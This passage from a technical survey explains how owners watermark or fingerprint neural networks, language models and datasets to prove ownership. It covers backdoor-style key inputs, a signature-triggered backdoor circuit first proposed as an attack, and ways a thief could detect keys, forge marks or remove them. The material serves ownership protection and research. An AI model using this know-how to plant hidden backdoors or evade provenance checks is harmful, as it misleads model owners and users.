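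The same can happen with language models. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) observes that different models often give very similar answers to easy factual questions, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. If the original model got this wrong and the owner trained it to answer "Albert Einstein", the new answer would differ from the original answer but match almost every other model's.

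A useful key therefore also needs a label t(x) that independent models rarely give it. Three possible labels for the photograph of the ship compare as follows.

| Required label | Different from the original's? | Do independent models give it? | What a match can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ship" | Yes | Usually | The watermarked model from the original |
| "airplane" | No | Sometimes | At best, the owner's models from other people's |
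| "frog" | Yes | Rarely | The watermarked model from both |

### Recognising a model by its own peculiarities

The "airplane" label suggests an alternative to watermarking. A model's existing mistakes and other peculiarities may be distinctive enough to identify it without the owner changing anything. Such peculiarities are called intrinsic fingerprints.

Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, identify language models by how their outputs change when a question is slightly altered. They gave each model 971 multiple-choice questions, each in its original form and in 13 altered versions, and recorded how the probabilities of answers A, B, C and D shifted. For each pair of models, they compared the directions of the shifts on the 25 questions where both models' probabilities shifted most.

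The test covered 34 published models, 22 of them derived from a documented parent model. The method ranked the right parent first in all 22 cases. Parents always scored higher than models from other families, but a randomly chosen pair of a model and its parent outscored a randomly chosen non-parent pair from the same family only about 90% of the time.

The method also requires the probabilities of all four answers, which many services don't reveal. Li and colleagues use only the text of the replies. They generate questions suited to the service, then compare its replies with those of known models. With 27 candidate models and 18 different sets of background instructions, they identified the right model 80.6% of the time.

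An intrinsic fingerprint may be enough for an owner to link a suspect service to a family of models. Customers keep the original's exact behaviour, and the method works on models that the owner released without a watermark. But Zeng and colleagues caution that their score alone doesn't prove lineage or ownership. The score is the same in whichever order two models are compared, so it can't show which one derives from the other.

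If a marked copy and an unmarked leak give the same answers to every query, no query-based fingerprint can distinguish them. The same is true of identical copies sold to two customers.

An owner can tell customers' copies apart by giving each copy a different combination of labels on the keys. If one customer's copy labels a key "frog" and another's labels it "truck", a single query distinguishes them. With ten possible labels, three keys are enough for 1,000 customers. A careful owner would use more keys, so that one altered label doesn't point to the wrong customer.

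Many fingerprinting methods also ignore differences between models. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLIPS* that methods for ownership disputes deliberately treat fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model as the same model, because the owner wants to catch all of them. Their method distinguishes these versions so that regulators can check whether a service still runs the configuration they inspected. It prompts a model for random sequences of two symbols or words, then looks for statistical biases in the results.

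With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the right one of 237 configurations of 25 models 77% of the time. It did much worse with unfamiliar configurations. When a tenth of the configurations were new, it flagged 41% of those, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Identification also depends on the configurations behaving differently, for example because they have different instructions or choose tokens more randomly, so FLIPS couldn't distinguish two customers' identical copies running with identical settings.

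### Marks in the weights

An owner who can get the suspect's weights can instead use a weight-based mark, such as the 256-bit string of Uchida and colleagues, which can identify a copy without requiring any particular answer to change.

In NeuralMark, a scheme by Yao and colleagues, the secret key is a table of random numbers. The owner puts the table through a hash function, which turns data into a string of bits that nobody can feasibly reverse. The resulting 256 bits are the watermark, and they also determine which weights carry it. The owner lines up the bits with the weights of a layer, repeating the bits as needed, and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. The owner then does the same with the kept weights, for four rounds by default. Training adjusts the weights until a calculation on averages of the selected weights and the secret table gives back the 256 bits.

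A suspect model passes the check if at least 88.29% of the bits match and the watermark is the hash of the secret key. A forger who invents a key matches about half the bits by chance and reaches the threshold with a probability below 2^-128.

The hash guards against a different kind of forgery. Yao and colleagues could forge a watermark under Uchida and colleagues' scheme by inventing one and then calculating a secret key that extracted it perfectly from a network they hadn't altered. They didn't attempt this calculation against NeuralMark, because they argue that the hash makes it infeasible. Instead, they tried ten random watermarks on a CIFAR-10 network with NeuralMark, and only 48.56% of the bits matched.

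They also tried to overwrite the mark by training in a second one. With moderately aggressive training, 92.18% of the original bits survived, still above the threshold. More aggressive training reduced this to 50.78%, but the network's accuracy also fell, from over 90% to about 75%.

NeuralMark doesn't require a marked network's outputs to differ from the original's, but it allows them to. On CIFAR-10, one network scored 94.50% with the mark and 94.76% without it, so the two versions must have classified some images differently.

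If a judge can read the weights, a mark stored in them can distinguish a marked copy from an unmarked leak even when their answers are identical. It can also distinguish customers' copies if the owner uses a different secret key for each. But an owner with only a web interface can't read the mark, and a new network trained on the marked one's answers has its own weights, which don't carry it. Reordering the neurons is another threat, because NeuralMark selects weights by position. An owner who kept the original weights might be able to restore the old order, but the basic check doesn't include this step.

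### Different answers that are equally valid

An owner can check a mark through queries only if it changes some outputs, but these changes needn't make the program much less useful. Nishimaki marks a message-signing program by making it unable to sign one particular message, and calls this gap a hole. The judge asks the program to sign that message and also tries some others, because a broken program that signs nothing would also fail on that message. To fill the hole, a thief would have to sign the message without the full signing key, which is forgery, so removing the mark is as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

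Goyal and colleagues avoid even this small loss by using a looser standard that only requires the marked program's signatures to be valid. To stop a thief from blanking the extra field that holds the mark, the owner can make the signature cover the field and give the marked program a restricted signing key that works only when the field contains the mark. They show that signatures with a lasting mark require only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is a much weaker assumption than obfuscation. They similarly require a marked decryption program to decrypt every valid message correctly but allow it to respond differently to malformed ones.

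The marked program's outputs still differ from the original's, as the query argument requires, but its users lose nothing they need. An image classifier allows few such changes, because a clear photograph of a ship has only one right label among the ten. One label is as valid as another only for pictures that have no true label, such as the abstract key images. A language model allows many more such changes, since it can often answer the same request in many equally good ways.

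## Choosing the key inputs and the outputs they must give

The owner of an image classifier has to choose the key pictures and the label each must receive. These choices are linked because the picture determines which labels, if any, are correct. The running example pairs abstract pictures with random labels. Other schemes stamp logos on photographs, use pictures from another task, or relabel ordinary photographs without altering them.

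A good key image changes the network's other answers very little and doesn't look suspicious to the operator of the suspect service. An operator who recognises a key can defeat the check without altering the stolen model, by returning a random label for that query and answering all other queries normally.

### Five kinds of key picture

The simplest key is an ordinary photograph with something added. Molloy and colleagues stamped a word or symbol on training pictures, or covered them with random noise, and gave them all the same wrong label. When Namba and Sakuma reproduced this on CIFAR-10, they trained the network to label a ship stamped with the word "test" as an airplane. They stamped 40,478 pictures, about the number of training photographs that didn't show airplanes, because the network had to learn the word itself rather than memorize particular pictures. The network learns a rule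 that covers any stamped photograph, including new ones, so the stamp works much like the sticker on the stop signs. This rule can make the network mislabel customers' pictures that happen to have similar lettering or grain. An operator can also look for the stamp, which is visible and the same in every query.

Molloy and colleagues also took keys from an unrelated task, such as handwritten 1s that a photograph classifier must label "airplane". Customers of such a service have little reason to send handwritten digits, so changing the output only on those digits should rarely affect anyone. These labels are easy to change, perhaps because the unmarked network gives no class a high probability. In an example from MPAI, a standards body, an unmarked CIFAR-10 network labelled an unrelated picture "frog" with 10% confidence, which is what an even split across its ten classes would give. The marked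 network labelled it "truck" with 97% confidence. But anyone inspecting the service's traffic would immediately notice a handwritten 1 among the photographs.

Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures have the same advantage and drawback. The group also tested them on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand categories. The unmarked network gave the required output for none of the key pictures and the marked one for all of them. Test accuracy was 66.64% without the mark and 66.51% with it.

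To make a key near the decision boundary, the owner starts with an ordinary picture and calculates a change to its pixels that brings it close to the point where the network would switch to another label. A small shift of the boundary is then enough to change the network's answer on the key, although it may also change the answers on ordinary pictures close to the boundary. To a person, the key looks like a grainy version of the original picture.

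Namba and Sakuma use unaltered training photographs as their keys. They drew 30 at random and gave each a random wrong label, so that the network would, for example, label one dog "cat" and still label other dogs correctly. They reason that the operator, who sees only the pictures, can't tell them from normal traffic. But learning to label one ordinary dog "cat" may make the network mislabel similar dogs too. If a key comes from a public collection, a customer might also send that same picture and get the wrong label.

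### Unusual keys disturb less but stand out more

These designs suggest a trade-off: the less a key resembles ordinary pictures, the less training on it should affect the network's outputs for those pictures, but the easier the key is to spot. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) provide a rough test of this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*. They built 11 watermarking schemes on each of five collections of pictures, measured the change in accuracy, and then tried to detect the keys as an operator might.

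Lee and colleagues built their detector from autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures reconstructs similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. They trained one for each class. They ran each query through the marked model, reconstructed the picture with the autoencoder for the label the model returned, and treated the query as a key if the reconstruction differed too much from the original. Half the test queries were keys, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for six kinds of key on some of the collections, including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

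| Keys | Accuracy change, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy change, CIFAR-100 | Detector right, CIFAR-10 | Detector right, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo added | +0.12 | −0.66 | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Noise added | +0.23 | +0.40 | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Unrelated task | −0.06 | +0.14 | 49.7% | 98.3% |
| Abstract pictures | −0.04 | +0.09 | 67.5% | 99.5% |
| Near the boundary | −1.18 | −0.59 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Relabelled training pictures | −0.35 | −0.84 | 78.0% | 62.5% |

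The accuracy figures weakly support the first half of the trade-off. Averaged over all five collections, relabelled training pictures lowered accuracy by 0.45 points, while abstract and unrelated pictures barely changed it. But each figure comes from a single marked model, and Namba and Sakuma's scheme also changes how the network uses its weights, which could explain some of the loss. In their own test on CIFAR-10, the marked network scored slightly higher than the unmarked one (92.0% against 91.3%). Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, so none of these figures measures disturbance directly.

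Unusual keys can lower a network's accuracy more than ordinary ones do. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues use pictures of pure noise with random labels, chosen so that the network's internal representation of them is far from that of any training picture. In Lee and colleagues' tests, these keys lowered accuracy by 1.28 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.10 on CIFAR-100, more than relabelled photographs did. The detector also classified every CIFAR-10 query correctly.

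On MNIST, relabelled pictures were much harder to detect than any other kind in the table, as expected from the trade-off. But on CIFAR-10, the detector did no better than guessing on pictures from an unrelated task. This is probably a weakness of the detector, because an autoencoder may reconstruct a simple picture well even if it wasn't trained on anything similar. An operator could still detect these pictures by training another network to tell digits from photographs, or by looking at them.

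The 78% for relabelled photographs is a bigger problem for the owner, because Namba and Sakuma had argued that nobody could distinguish these keys from normal queries. The operator doesn't know the required label, but can see the label the stolen model returns. If the model labels a normal-looking picture of a dog "cat", the autoencoder for cats is likely to reconstruct it badly, revealing that the picture and label don't match.

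Detection also depends on the service's ordinary pictures and on details of the key, such as the colour of its text. Namba and Sakuma's detector caught 98% of CIFAR-10 keys marked with the word "test" in grey, but only 14% of similar keys for a traffic-sign classifier. When they printed the word in blue, the detector caught 95% of the traffic-sign keys.

### Three ways to differ from the original

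The required label can differ from the original model's answer in three ways:

- It can be wrong where the original is right, such as "airplane" for a ship. A match is good evidence of copying, but every key is a deliberate error.
- It can be right where the original is wrong. Nobody is worse off, but a better independent model may match too.
- It can be arbitrary where no answer is correct, such as "automobile" for an abstract picture. This is neither an error nor an improvement.

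The owner normally requires wrong answers for stamped, noisy and relabelled photographs, while abstract pictures and those from unrelated tasks have no correct answer. Requiring right answers is harder, because the owner has to find pictures that the original network gets wrong and that other people's models will get wrong too.

### Frontier stitching

Le Merrer and colleagues look for such pictures near the decision boundary, or frontier, where answers vary from model to model and a small change is enough. Their method, frontier stitching, has four steps, which they tested on networks that classify handwritten digits:

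1. Take digits that the network classifies correctly. For every pixel, calculate whether making it lighter or darker would increase the network's error, and shift it in that direction by a fixed amount, ε.
2. Sort the altered pictures. A true adversary is one that the network now gets wrong, such as a 2 that it labels "9". A false adversary is one that it still gets right, although the picture is now closer to the frontier.
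3. Pick equal numbers of each for the key set, and give every key the label of the digit it came from.
4. Fine-tune the network until it classifies all the keys correctly.

In the last step, the true adversaries move the frontier outward until they are on its correct side. The false adversaries are already on the correct side and must stay there, which limits how far the frontier can move. Because the false adversaries don't change sides, they do not distinguish the marked model from the original.

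With 100 keys, the accuracy of one simple network fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It had been wrong on about 1.6% of digits, so its errors rose by about half. A recurrent network lost almost no accuracy. These averages may somewhat understate the loss because Le Merrer and his co-authors kept only key sets that the networks learned within a set number of passes.

The size of ε also matters. With pixel values from 0 to 1, shifts of 0.025 and 0.1 sometimes produced keys that unmarked networks also classified correctly, so these networks passed the ownership test. With a shift of 0.5, unmarked networks misclassified enough keys to fail the test.

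Namba and Sakuma object that frontier stitching is the same procedure as adversarial training, a standard way of making networks robust in which a developer alters pictures to fool the network and then trains it to classify them correctly. A competitor who did this without copying the owner's network could end up with one that also classifies the owner's keys correctly, and the test would wrongly identify it as a copy. In their experiments without any attack, frontier stitching was the only method that failed to separate marked from unmarked models perfectly, because the unmarked models sometimes classified the keys correctly.

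Le Merrer and his colleagues had noticed the connection, but they treated adversarial training as a way for a thief to overwrite the mark. Their test for false positives used unmarked networks retrained in the normal way, so it doesn't answer the objection. Adi and colleagues also note that the method relies on pictures that fool one network fooling others too, and that it is unclear when this happens. An owner using the method should therefore test the keys on independent networks that have had adversarial training, as well as ordinary ones.

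### Domain Watermark

*Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) also requires correct answers, but it marks a dataset rather than a model. The dataset's owner publishes pictures and wants to recognise models that other people train on them. The owner never handles those models, so the mark has to enter them through the published pictures.

Guo and colleagues define the harmful degree, H, as the share of keys that the marked model gets wrong by the ground truth. For N keys x₁ to x_N with true labels y₁ to y_N:

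H = (number of keys for which the marked model's label for xᵢ differs from yᵢ) / N

The relative harmful degree, Ĥ, is the marked model's H minus the H of an unmarked model on the same keys. It ranges from −1, if the mark changes every answer from wrong to right, to +1, if it changes every answer from right to wrong. On CIFAR-10, when the keys were pictures stamped with a pattern and given one shared wrong label, the marked model had an H of 1.00. The unmarked model got 9% of the same pictures wrong, so Ĥ was 0.91. Neither H nor Ĥ applies to abstract pictures, which have no true label.

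To get a low H, the owner needs pictures that ordinary models misclassify and models trained on the dataset classify correctly. Guo and colleagues train a generator to restyle pictures. Its main objective is to minimise the information shared between the features a network extracts from the original picture and those it extracts from the restyled one, while a penalty keeps the object's class recognisable. Networks trained on ordinary photographs then fail on the new style.

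Restyled pictures added to the dataset to teach the style would look odd enough for users to notice and remove, so Guo and colleagues alter a tenth of the ordinary pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16 of its 255 levels and leaving the labels as they are. They calculate these changes so that a network trained on the dataset also learns to classify the restyled pictures. An extra term in the calculation discourages the network from getting equally good at other unfamiliar styles, which would make the mark less distinctive.

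| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Marked model right on ordinary pictures | 90.86% | 59.10% |
| Marked model right on restyled pictures | 90.45% | 58.06% |
| Unmarked model right on restyled pictures | 13% | 6% |
| Harmful degree, H | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Relative harmful degree, Ĥ | −0.77 | −0.52 |

The seven backdoor methods that Guo and colleagues tested for comparison had an H between 0.85 and 1.00 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, Domain Watermark's H of 0.42 mostly reflects the model's normal error rate. The researchers accept that a model can't be expected to do better on the hard pictures than on the ordinary ones, so the share of matches is lower than for a backdoor.

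The check compares the probability a suspect model gives to the true label of an ordinary picture with the probability it gives to the same label after the picture is restyled. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 0.04 for a marked model and 0.80 for an unmarked one. The check requires probabilities, which not every service returns.

A watermark can be harmless in this sense and still change many of the network's answers. The marked CIFAR-10 model's answers must differ from the unmarked one's on at least 77% of restyled pictures, and the owner can restyle any photograph. Relabelling a hundred photographs would change far fewer answers if the change stayed confined to them, but every changed answer would be wrong. Correct answers also leave the mark open to the same doubt as frontier stitching, because a competitor's model trained on a much wider range of styles might classify the restyled pictures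 correctly without having used the dataset.

### Whether deliberate errors do harm

Guo and colleagues argue that a backdoor watermark can never be truly harmless, because it works by making a model misclassify pictures that it would otherwise get right. Anyone who discovers the pattern can use it to cause errors. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, had called a mark harmless if it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than a chosen amount. By that definition, a stamped pattern can be harmless even if the model mislabels every stamped picture. Yiming Li is an author of both papers, so the stricter measure is partly a revision of his earlier one.

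Deliberate errors are arguably tolerable because the keys are secret and rare, and a wrong answer harms no one if only the owner ever sends a key. Adi and colleagues require that two independently drawn key sets almost never share a picture, and a customer is similarly unlikely to send a key by accident.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different keys. A stamped pattern is dangerous once someone learns it, because they can put it on any picture and know what the network will answer. On a street-sign classifier, this would allow the sticker attack. Someone who learns the hundred abstract pictures can make the network label abstract pictures "automobile", which is of little use to an attacker. A relabelled photograph carries a risk between these two, because the network mislabels a real object, but only in one picture as long as the change hasn't spread to others.

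Secrecy is also weaker for datasets than for models. The stamped pictures are in the published collection, where anyone can look for them, and people who train on it in good faith get a backdoor they didn't ask for. Guo and colleagues' objection is strongest here. One earlier compromise varies the wrong answers, so an attacker can cause an error but can't choose which. Guo and colleagues still measured an H of at least 0.85 for two versions of it on CIFAR-10.

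### One shared label or random labels

A shared label suits keys that have a pattern in common. The network can learn a single rule, such as "this stamp means airplane", and the owner can make more keys by stamping new photographs. The owner can also compare a suspect model's answers to the same photograph with and without the stamp, as Li and colleagues do. They leave out photographs of real airplanes, which would get that label anyway. If the probability of "airplane" jumps when the stamp is added, a general tendency to answer "airplane" can't explain the change.

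The disadvantage of using one rule for all the keys is that they depend on one another. A single revealed key can expose the rule, and a thief who makes the model unlearn it removes all the keys at once. An independent model can also match many keys by accident. If the keys are handwritten 1s, for example, an unmarked photograph classifier might give most of them the same label because they look so alike. If that happens to be the label the owner chose, the model will match most of the keys, and a simple count of matches will be misleading.

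Random labels avoid this by giving the network no common rule. Adi and colleagues point out that revealing some of their keys discloses nothing about the others, so an owner can reveal the key set one part at a time. They also expect random pictures and labels to make it extremely hard for an attacker to reconstruct keys from the network. But the network has to memorise each key separately, so the owner can't make new ones after training. Namba and Sakuma used only 30 keys for the methods that rely on memorising individual pictures, because using more reduced test accuracy. They also found that pruning or further training could easily remove a watermark made of relabelled photographs unless they changed the training method.

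### Matching the choice to the situation

| Situation | Key pictures | Required labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner wants little disturbance and doesn't expect the operator to screen queries | Abstract pictures | Random | Easy to notice among ordinary photographs |
| The operator probably screens queries for odd pictures | Unaltered training photographs | Random wrong labels | Similar photographs may change label, and the answer visibly doesn't fit the picture |
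| The owner has many services to check and wants new pictures for each | Photographs with a secret stamp | One shared wrong label | Anyone who learns the stamp can cause errors at will |
| Customers can't accept deliberate errors | Altered pictures near the boundary | Correct labels | Independent models with adversarial training may match |
| The owner publishes a dataset and never handles the model | Restyled pictures that ordinary models get wrong | Correct labels | Changes answers on a whole style of picture, and models trained on more varied data may match |

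## Training the change in and checking that the rest is unchanged

With the keys and their required outputs chosen, the owner has to make the network give those outputs. This usually takes more training. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. For a classifier, it is usually the cross-entropy. Yang, Lao and Li, in *Robust Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Bi-level Optimization*, write the objective for a watermark as a weighted sum of two losses:

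L(w) = λ · (average loss on ordinary pictures) + (1 − λ) · (average loss on the keys)

Here w is the set of all the network's weights, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. The wanted label is the true one for an ordinary picture and t(x) for a key x. Training mostly preserves the answers on ordinary pictures when λ is close to 1, and the network learns the keys faster when λ is smaller.

This objective uses true labels, so it trains the watermarked model to be accurate even where that means disagreeing with the original model. An owner who has promised customers unchanged answers can instead use the original's output, f(x), as the target for ordinary pictures, which then don't need true labels.

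### Why a change at one input spreads

Suppose a tiny model computes its score for "airplane" by multiplying two features of a picture by two weights and adding the results. The key sample has the features (1, 1). To raise its score by 1, training can add 0.5 to each weight. A photograph with the features (1, 0) also uses the first weight, so its score rises by 0.5. A photograph with the features (1, −1) keeps its score, because the two changes cancel out.

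The same happens in a network with millions of weights. Let g(x) be the gradient for a picture x, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss on x rises as that weight rises. A small training step on a key k changes the weights by −η·g(k), where η (eta) is the step size. The loss on another picture x then changes by approximately

−η · (g(k) · g(x)),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is zero, the step leaves the loss on x almost unchanged. If it is negative, the loss on x goes up. Two similar photographs of dogs rely on much the same weights, so if one is a key with the required label "cat" and the other should remain "dog", learning the first tends to make the second worse.

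The ordinary half of the objective counteracts this by pulling back the network's answers on ordinary pictures, but only on those that resemble the training pictures. For example, nothing in the objective keeps the network's answers on other abstract pictures unchanged.

### Two keys in every batch

A network learns from small batches of examples and adjusts its weights once per batch. Adi and colleagues used batches of 100 CIFAR photographs and added two randomly drawn keys to each batch. The 50,000 training photographs fill 500 batches, so one pass uses each photograph once and each of the 100 keys about ten times. If the loss is an average over all 102 pictures in a batch, this mix corresponds to a λ of about 0.98.

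They also tried four and eight keys per batch, but two gave the best results. They suspect the reason is batch normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales values by their mean and variance. During training it keeps running averages of both, which the finished network uses for every picture. Keys that look nothing like photographs shift these averages, and more keys per batch shift them further. The keys can therefore affect the network's answers on ordinary pictures through these averages as well as through the weights.

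Training a watermarked network from scratch takes a full training run, which was 60 passes over the data in the CIFAR experiments, and leaves no unmarked original for comparison. But watermarks added to an already trained network were easier to remove by later fine-tuning.

### Tying the keys to large weights

Namba and Sakuma train in their relabelled photographs with a method designed to resist pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. The method, exponential weighting, makes the network's answers depend mainly on its largest weights. In each layer, the network replaces every weight θᵢ with

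θᵢ′ = θᵢ · exp(T·|θᵢ|) / maxⱼ exp(T·|θⱼ|)

before using it. The denominator comes from the layer's largest weight, and T controls the strength of the effect. They used T = 2. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.0, it stays at 1.0, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.18, and a weight of 0.1 shrinks to 0.017. The largest of the three was ten times the smallest before the change and is about 60 times the smallest afterwards.

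The owner first trains the network normally, then switches every layer to the weighted form, and then trains it again on the ordinary pictures and the keys together. Each batch of 100 pictures comes with four keys, so each of the 30 keys appears about 60 times per pass through CIFAR-10.

The second step shrinks all but the largest weights in each layer, which changes the network's function before it has learned any keys. The retraining then has to restore the ordinary answers as well as teach the keys. It restored accuracy fairly well. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 66.9% without the mark and 67.4% with it, and on traffic signs it fell from 97.3% to 96.8%. On handwritten digits it fell from 99.6% to 99.2%, which doubled the number of errors. Even where accuracy recovered, a network changed this much may well give different answers on many individual pictures.

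### Changing only a few weights

Yang and colleagues try to limit the disturbance by choosing which weights training on the keys may change. They borrowed the idea from fault attacks, in which an attacker ruins a network by altering a few well-chosen weights in memory. Their keys are pictures near the network's decision boundary, where its classification is already uncertain.

The method alternates between two levels of optimisation:

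1. The inner level adjusts the pictures used for training. It makes a temporary copy of the network, trains the copy briefly on altered versions of the keys, and measures the copy's loss on the original keys. It then uses this loss to adjust the pixels of the altered versions, moving them towards the decision boundary so that they become harder cases.
2. The outer level trains the real network on these harder cases and on ordinary pictures. For every weight, it calculates the average size of the gradient on each of the two sets. The key loss may change only weights that are among the 2.5% with the largest gradients on the keys and also among the 2.5% with the smallest gradients on ordinary pictures.

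In the experiments, the outer level ran ten times, with three inner rounds each time.

The second selection rule follows from the formula for how changes spread. If g(x) is close to zero at the selected weights for every ordinary picture x, then g(k) · g(x) is also close to zero. But the formula holds only for small steps. In addition, a trained network's loss has a small gradient on pictures where the network is already confident and right, even at weights that strongly affect its answer.

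If the two rankings were unrelated, about 0.06% of the weights (2.5% of 2.5%) would pass both tests. Yang and colleagues report changing fewer than 0.005% of the weights in a CIFAR-100 network and fewer than 0.025% in an ImageNet network. The scales of their graphs extend to ten times these shares, so the exact figures are uncertain. Their update rule also lets the ordinary loss adjust the weights that the key samples are not allowed to change, which is hard to reconcile with so few changes overall.

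The reported losses in accuracy are small. With 20 keys, they were 0.05% on CIFAR-10, 0.08% on CIFAR-100 and 0.15% on ImageNet, where the network learned 97.5% of the keys. Yang and colleagues compare the CIFAR-10 figure with a loss of about 0.3% for Adi and colleagues' method. But Adi and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, which used 100 keys rather than 20, show a slight gain.

### Altering answers at the service

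An owner who runs the network as an online service can meet the ideal formula without any training by changing the replies before sending them. DAWN, by Szyller and colleagues, does this to watermark copies that customers train on the service's replies.

For each image x sent as a query, DAWN computes a keyed hash, a 256-bit string that depends on x and a secret key and looks random to anyone without the key. DAWN alters its reply if the first 128 bits, read as a number, are below r · 2¹²⁸, where r is the share of replies that the owner wants to alter. The other 128 bits determine how DAWN shuffles the highest probabilities in the network's output so that a wrong class comes first. Since both decisions depend only on the image and the key, the same image always gets the same reply, whoever sends it.

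A customer might notice an altered reply by sending almost the same picture again and getting a different label. To prevent this, DAWN can hash a coarse summary of the picture, taken from the middle of the network, so that near-identical pictures get the same treatment. The main experiments hashed the picture itself.

Outside the altered queries, the service gives exactly the same answers as the original model. But the key set is enormous, because it contains every picture whose hash falls below the threshold. DAWN can't distinguish thieves from honest customers, so both get wrong answers at the same rate. With r at 0.5%, a customer who sends 10,000 pictures gets about 50 altered replies. The owner knows this rate in advance, and accuracy can't fall by more than r. Szyller and colleagues report accuracy losses of 0.03% to 0.5%.

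DAWN does not mark the owner's network, so it protects only against people who train a new network on the replies, not against an employee who leaks the weights. In tests with 250 altered labels, most networks trained in the ordinary way learned nearly all of them, though this could take much longer. One small digit classifier needed 100 passes over the training data instead of 10.

### Adding a circuit that needs a signature

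Another way to keep the network unchanged is to place a second program beside it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) builds on a design that Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proposed in 2022 as an attack. Each input consists of a message and a digital signature. A small circuit checks the signature with a public key and replaces the network's output with its own if the signature is valid. Otherwise, the network's output passes through unchanged. Producing a valid signature requires the owner's secret key.

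An observer who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the circuit. So if the signature scheme is secure, the combined program agrees with the original except with negligible probability. This meets the second strictest of the four standards, and no form of training provides a comparable guarantee.

Ngo and colleagues used 100 handwritten digits as keys for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They computed each required label from a keyed hash of the picture. The CIFAR-10 program gave all 100 required labels with valid signatures and 14 without them. Test accuracy was 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet, identical to that of the networks alone.

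In this version, the judge sends each signature along with the picture, which is possible only if the suspect's service accepts signatures. Ngo and colleagues' attack version avoids this problem by hiding the signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which fit into the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, but a type designed to withstand quantum computers has about 19,000 bits, too many to fit. Hidden signatures are also fragile, because the circuit doesn't fire if the signature is even one pixel out of place.

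The main weakness is that a thief who has the files can delete the circuit, just as they could delete a list of exceptions. Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, but the proof assumes that the thief leaves the circuit in place. They therefore claim security only against people who query the model, and they also point out that a copy trained on the model's answers won't inherit the mark. According to their summary, Goldwasser and her co-authors also described a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who reads the weights, but only for networks trained with the random Fourier features method.

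| Method | What the owner changes | Answers outside the keys | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with keys in each batch | Potentially every weight | Unknown until measured | Any guarantee of agreement |
| Exponential weighting | The scale of nearly every weight, followed by retraining | Unknown until measured | Closeness to the original at the start of retraining |
| Two-level optimisation | A few selected weights, for the keys | Unknown until measured | A free choice of keys, which must be near the boundary |
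| DAWN | Replies to a fixed share of queries | Identical | Correct answers for some honest customers, and protection of the weights |
| Signature circuit | Nothing in the network | Identical unless someone forges a signature | Protection against anyone who can edit the program |

### What the accuracy figures show

Adi and colleagues' 2018 results became the standard evidence that training keys into a network reduces its accuracy only slightly, and results from later experiments with other data and classifiers look similar. The most recent of these, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues' *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), trained classifiers from scratch with 50 keys, averaged each result over three runs, and included ordinary neural networks for comparison. The table gives some of the largest and smallest changes in test accuracy, in percentage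 points.

| Experiment | Keys | Task | Without mark | With mark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues, finished network | 100 | CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.65% | +0.23 |
| Adi and colleagues, from scratch | 100 | CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | +0.39 |
| Adi and colleagues, finished network | 100 | CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.62% | −0.39 |
| Namba and Sakuma | 30 | Traffic signs | 97.3% | 96.8% | −0.5 |
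| Poursiami and colleagues, neural network | 50 | Smartphone motion data | 94.22% | 94.21% | −0.01 |
| Poursiami and colleagues, neural network | 50 | Spoken letters | 94.59% | 94.25% | −0.34 |
| Poursiami and colleagues, OnlineHD | 50 | Spoken letters | 93.29% | 92.71% | −0.58 |
| Poursiami and colleagues, OnlineHD | 50 | Smartphone motion data | 90.86% | 92.90% | +2.04 |

Differences this small are hard to interpret. Suppose two separately trained networks differ in correctness on 600 of 10,000 pictures, and each difference is equally likely to favour either network. One will then typically be ahead by about 25 pictures, or 0.25 points, even though neither is better. Most of the changes in the table could arise this way. The gain of 2.04 points shows how much accuracy can vary for reasons unrelated to the keys, and certainly isn't evidence that random keys help a classifier recognise movements.

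OnlineHD is one of the study's three hyperdimensional classifiers, which turn each input into a list of 10,000 numbers and keep one such list, a prototype, for each class. They pick the class whose prototype is most similar to the input's list. Because all the pictures in a class share one prototype, it is easy to see how keys and ordinary pictures interfere with each other.

The simplest type, Vanilla HDC, forms each class's prototype in a single pass by adding up the lists for all its training examples. Poursiami and colleagues define exposure as the total number of times keys are shown during training divided by the number of ordinary training examples. At 1% exposure, the digit classifier had about nine copies of each key among 43,200 training pictures. Each prototype was the sum of some 4,300 ordinary pictures and a few dozen copies of keys, and the classifier matched the keys no better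 than chance.

Poursiami and colleagues then raised the exposure for this type. The keys needed 15% exposure on digits, or about 130 copies of each key, and 7.5% on spoken letters, both with only a minor loss of accuracy. On motion data they needed 25%, and the network lost substantial accuracy. On pictures of clothing, the keys still failed the stricter of two ownership tests at 50%.

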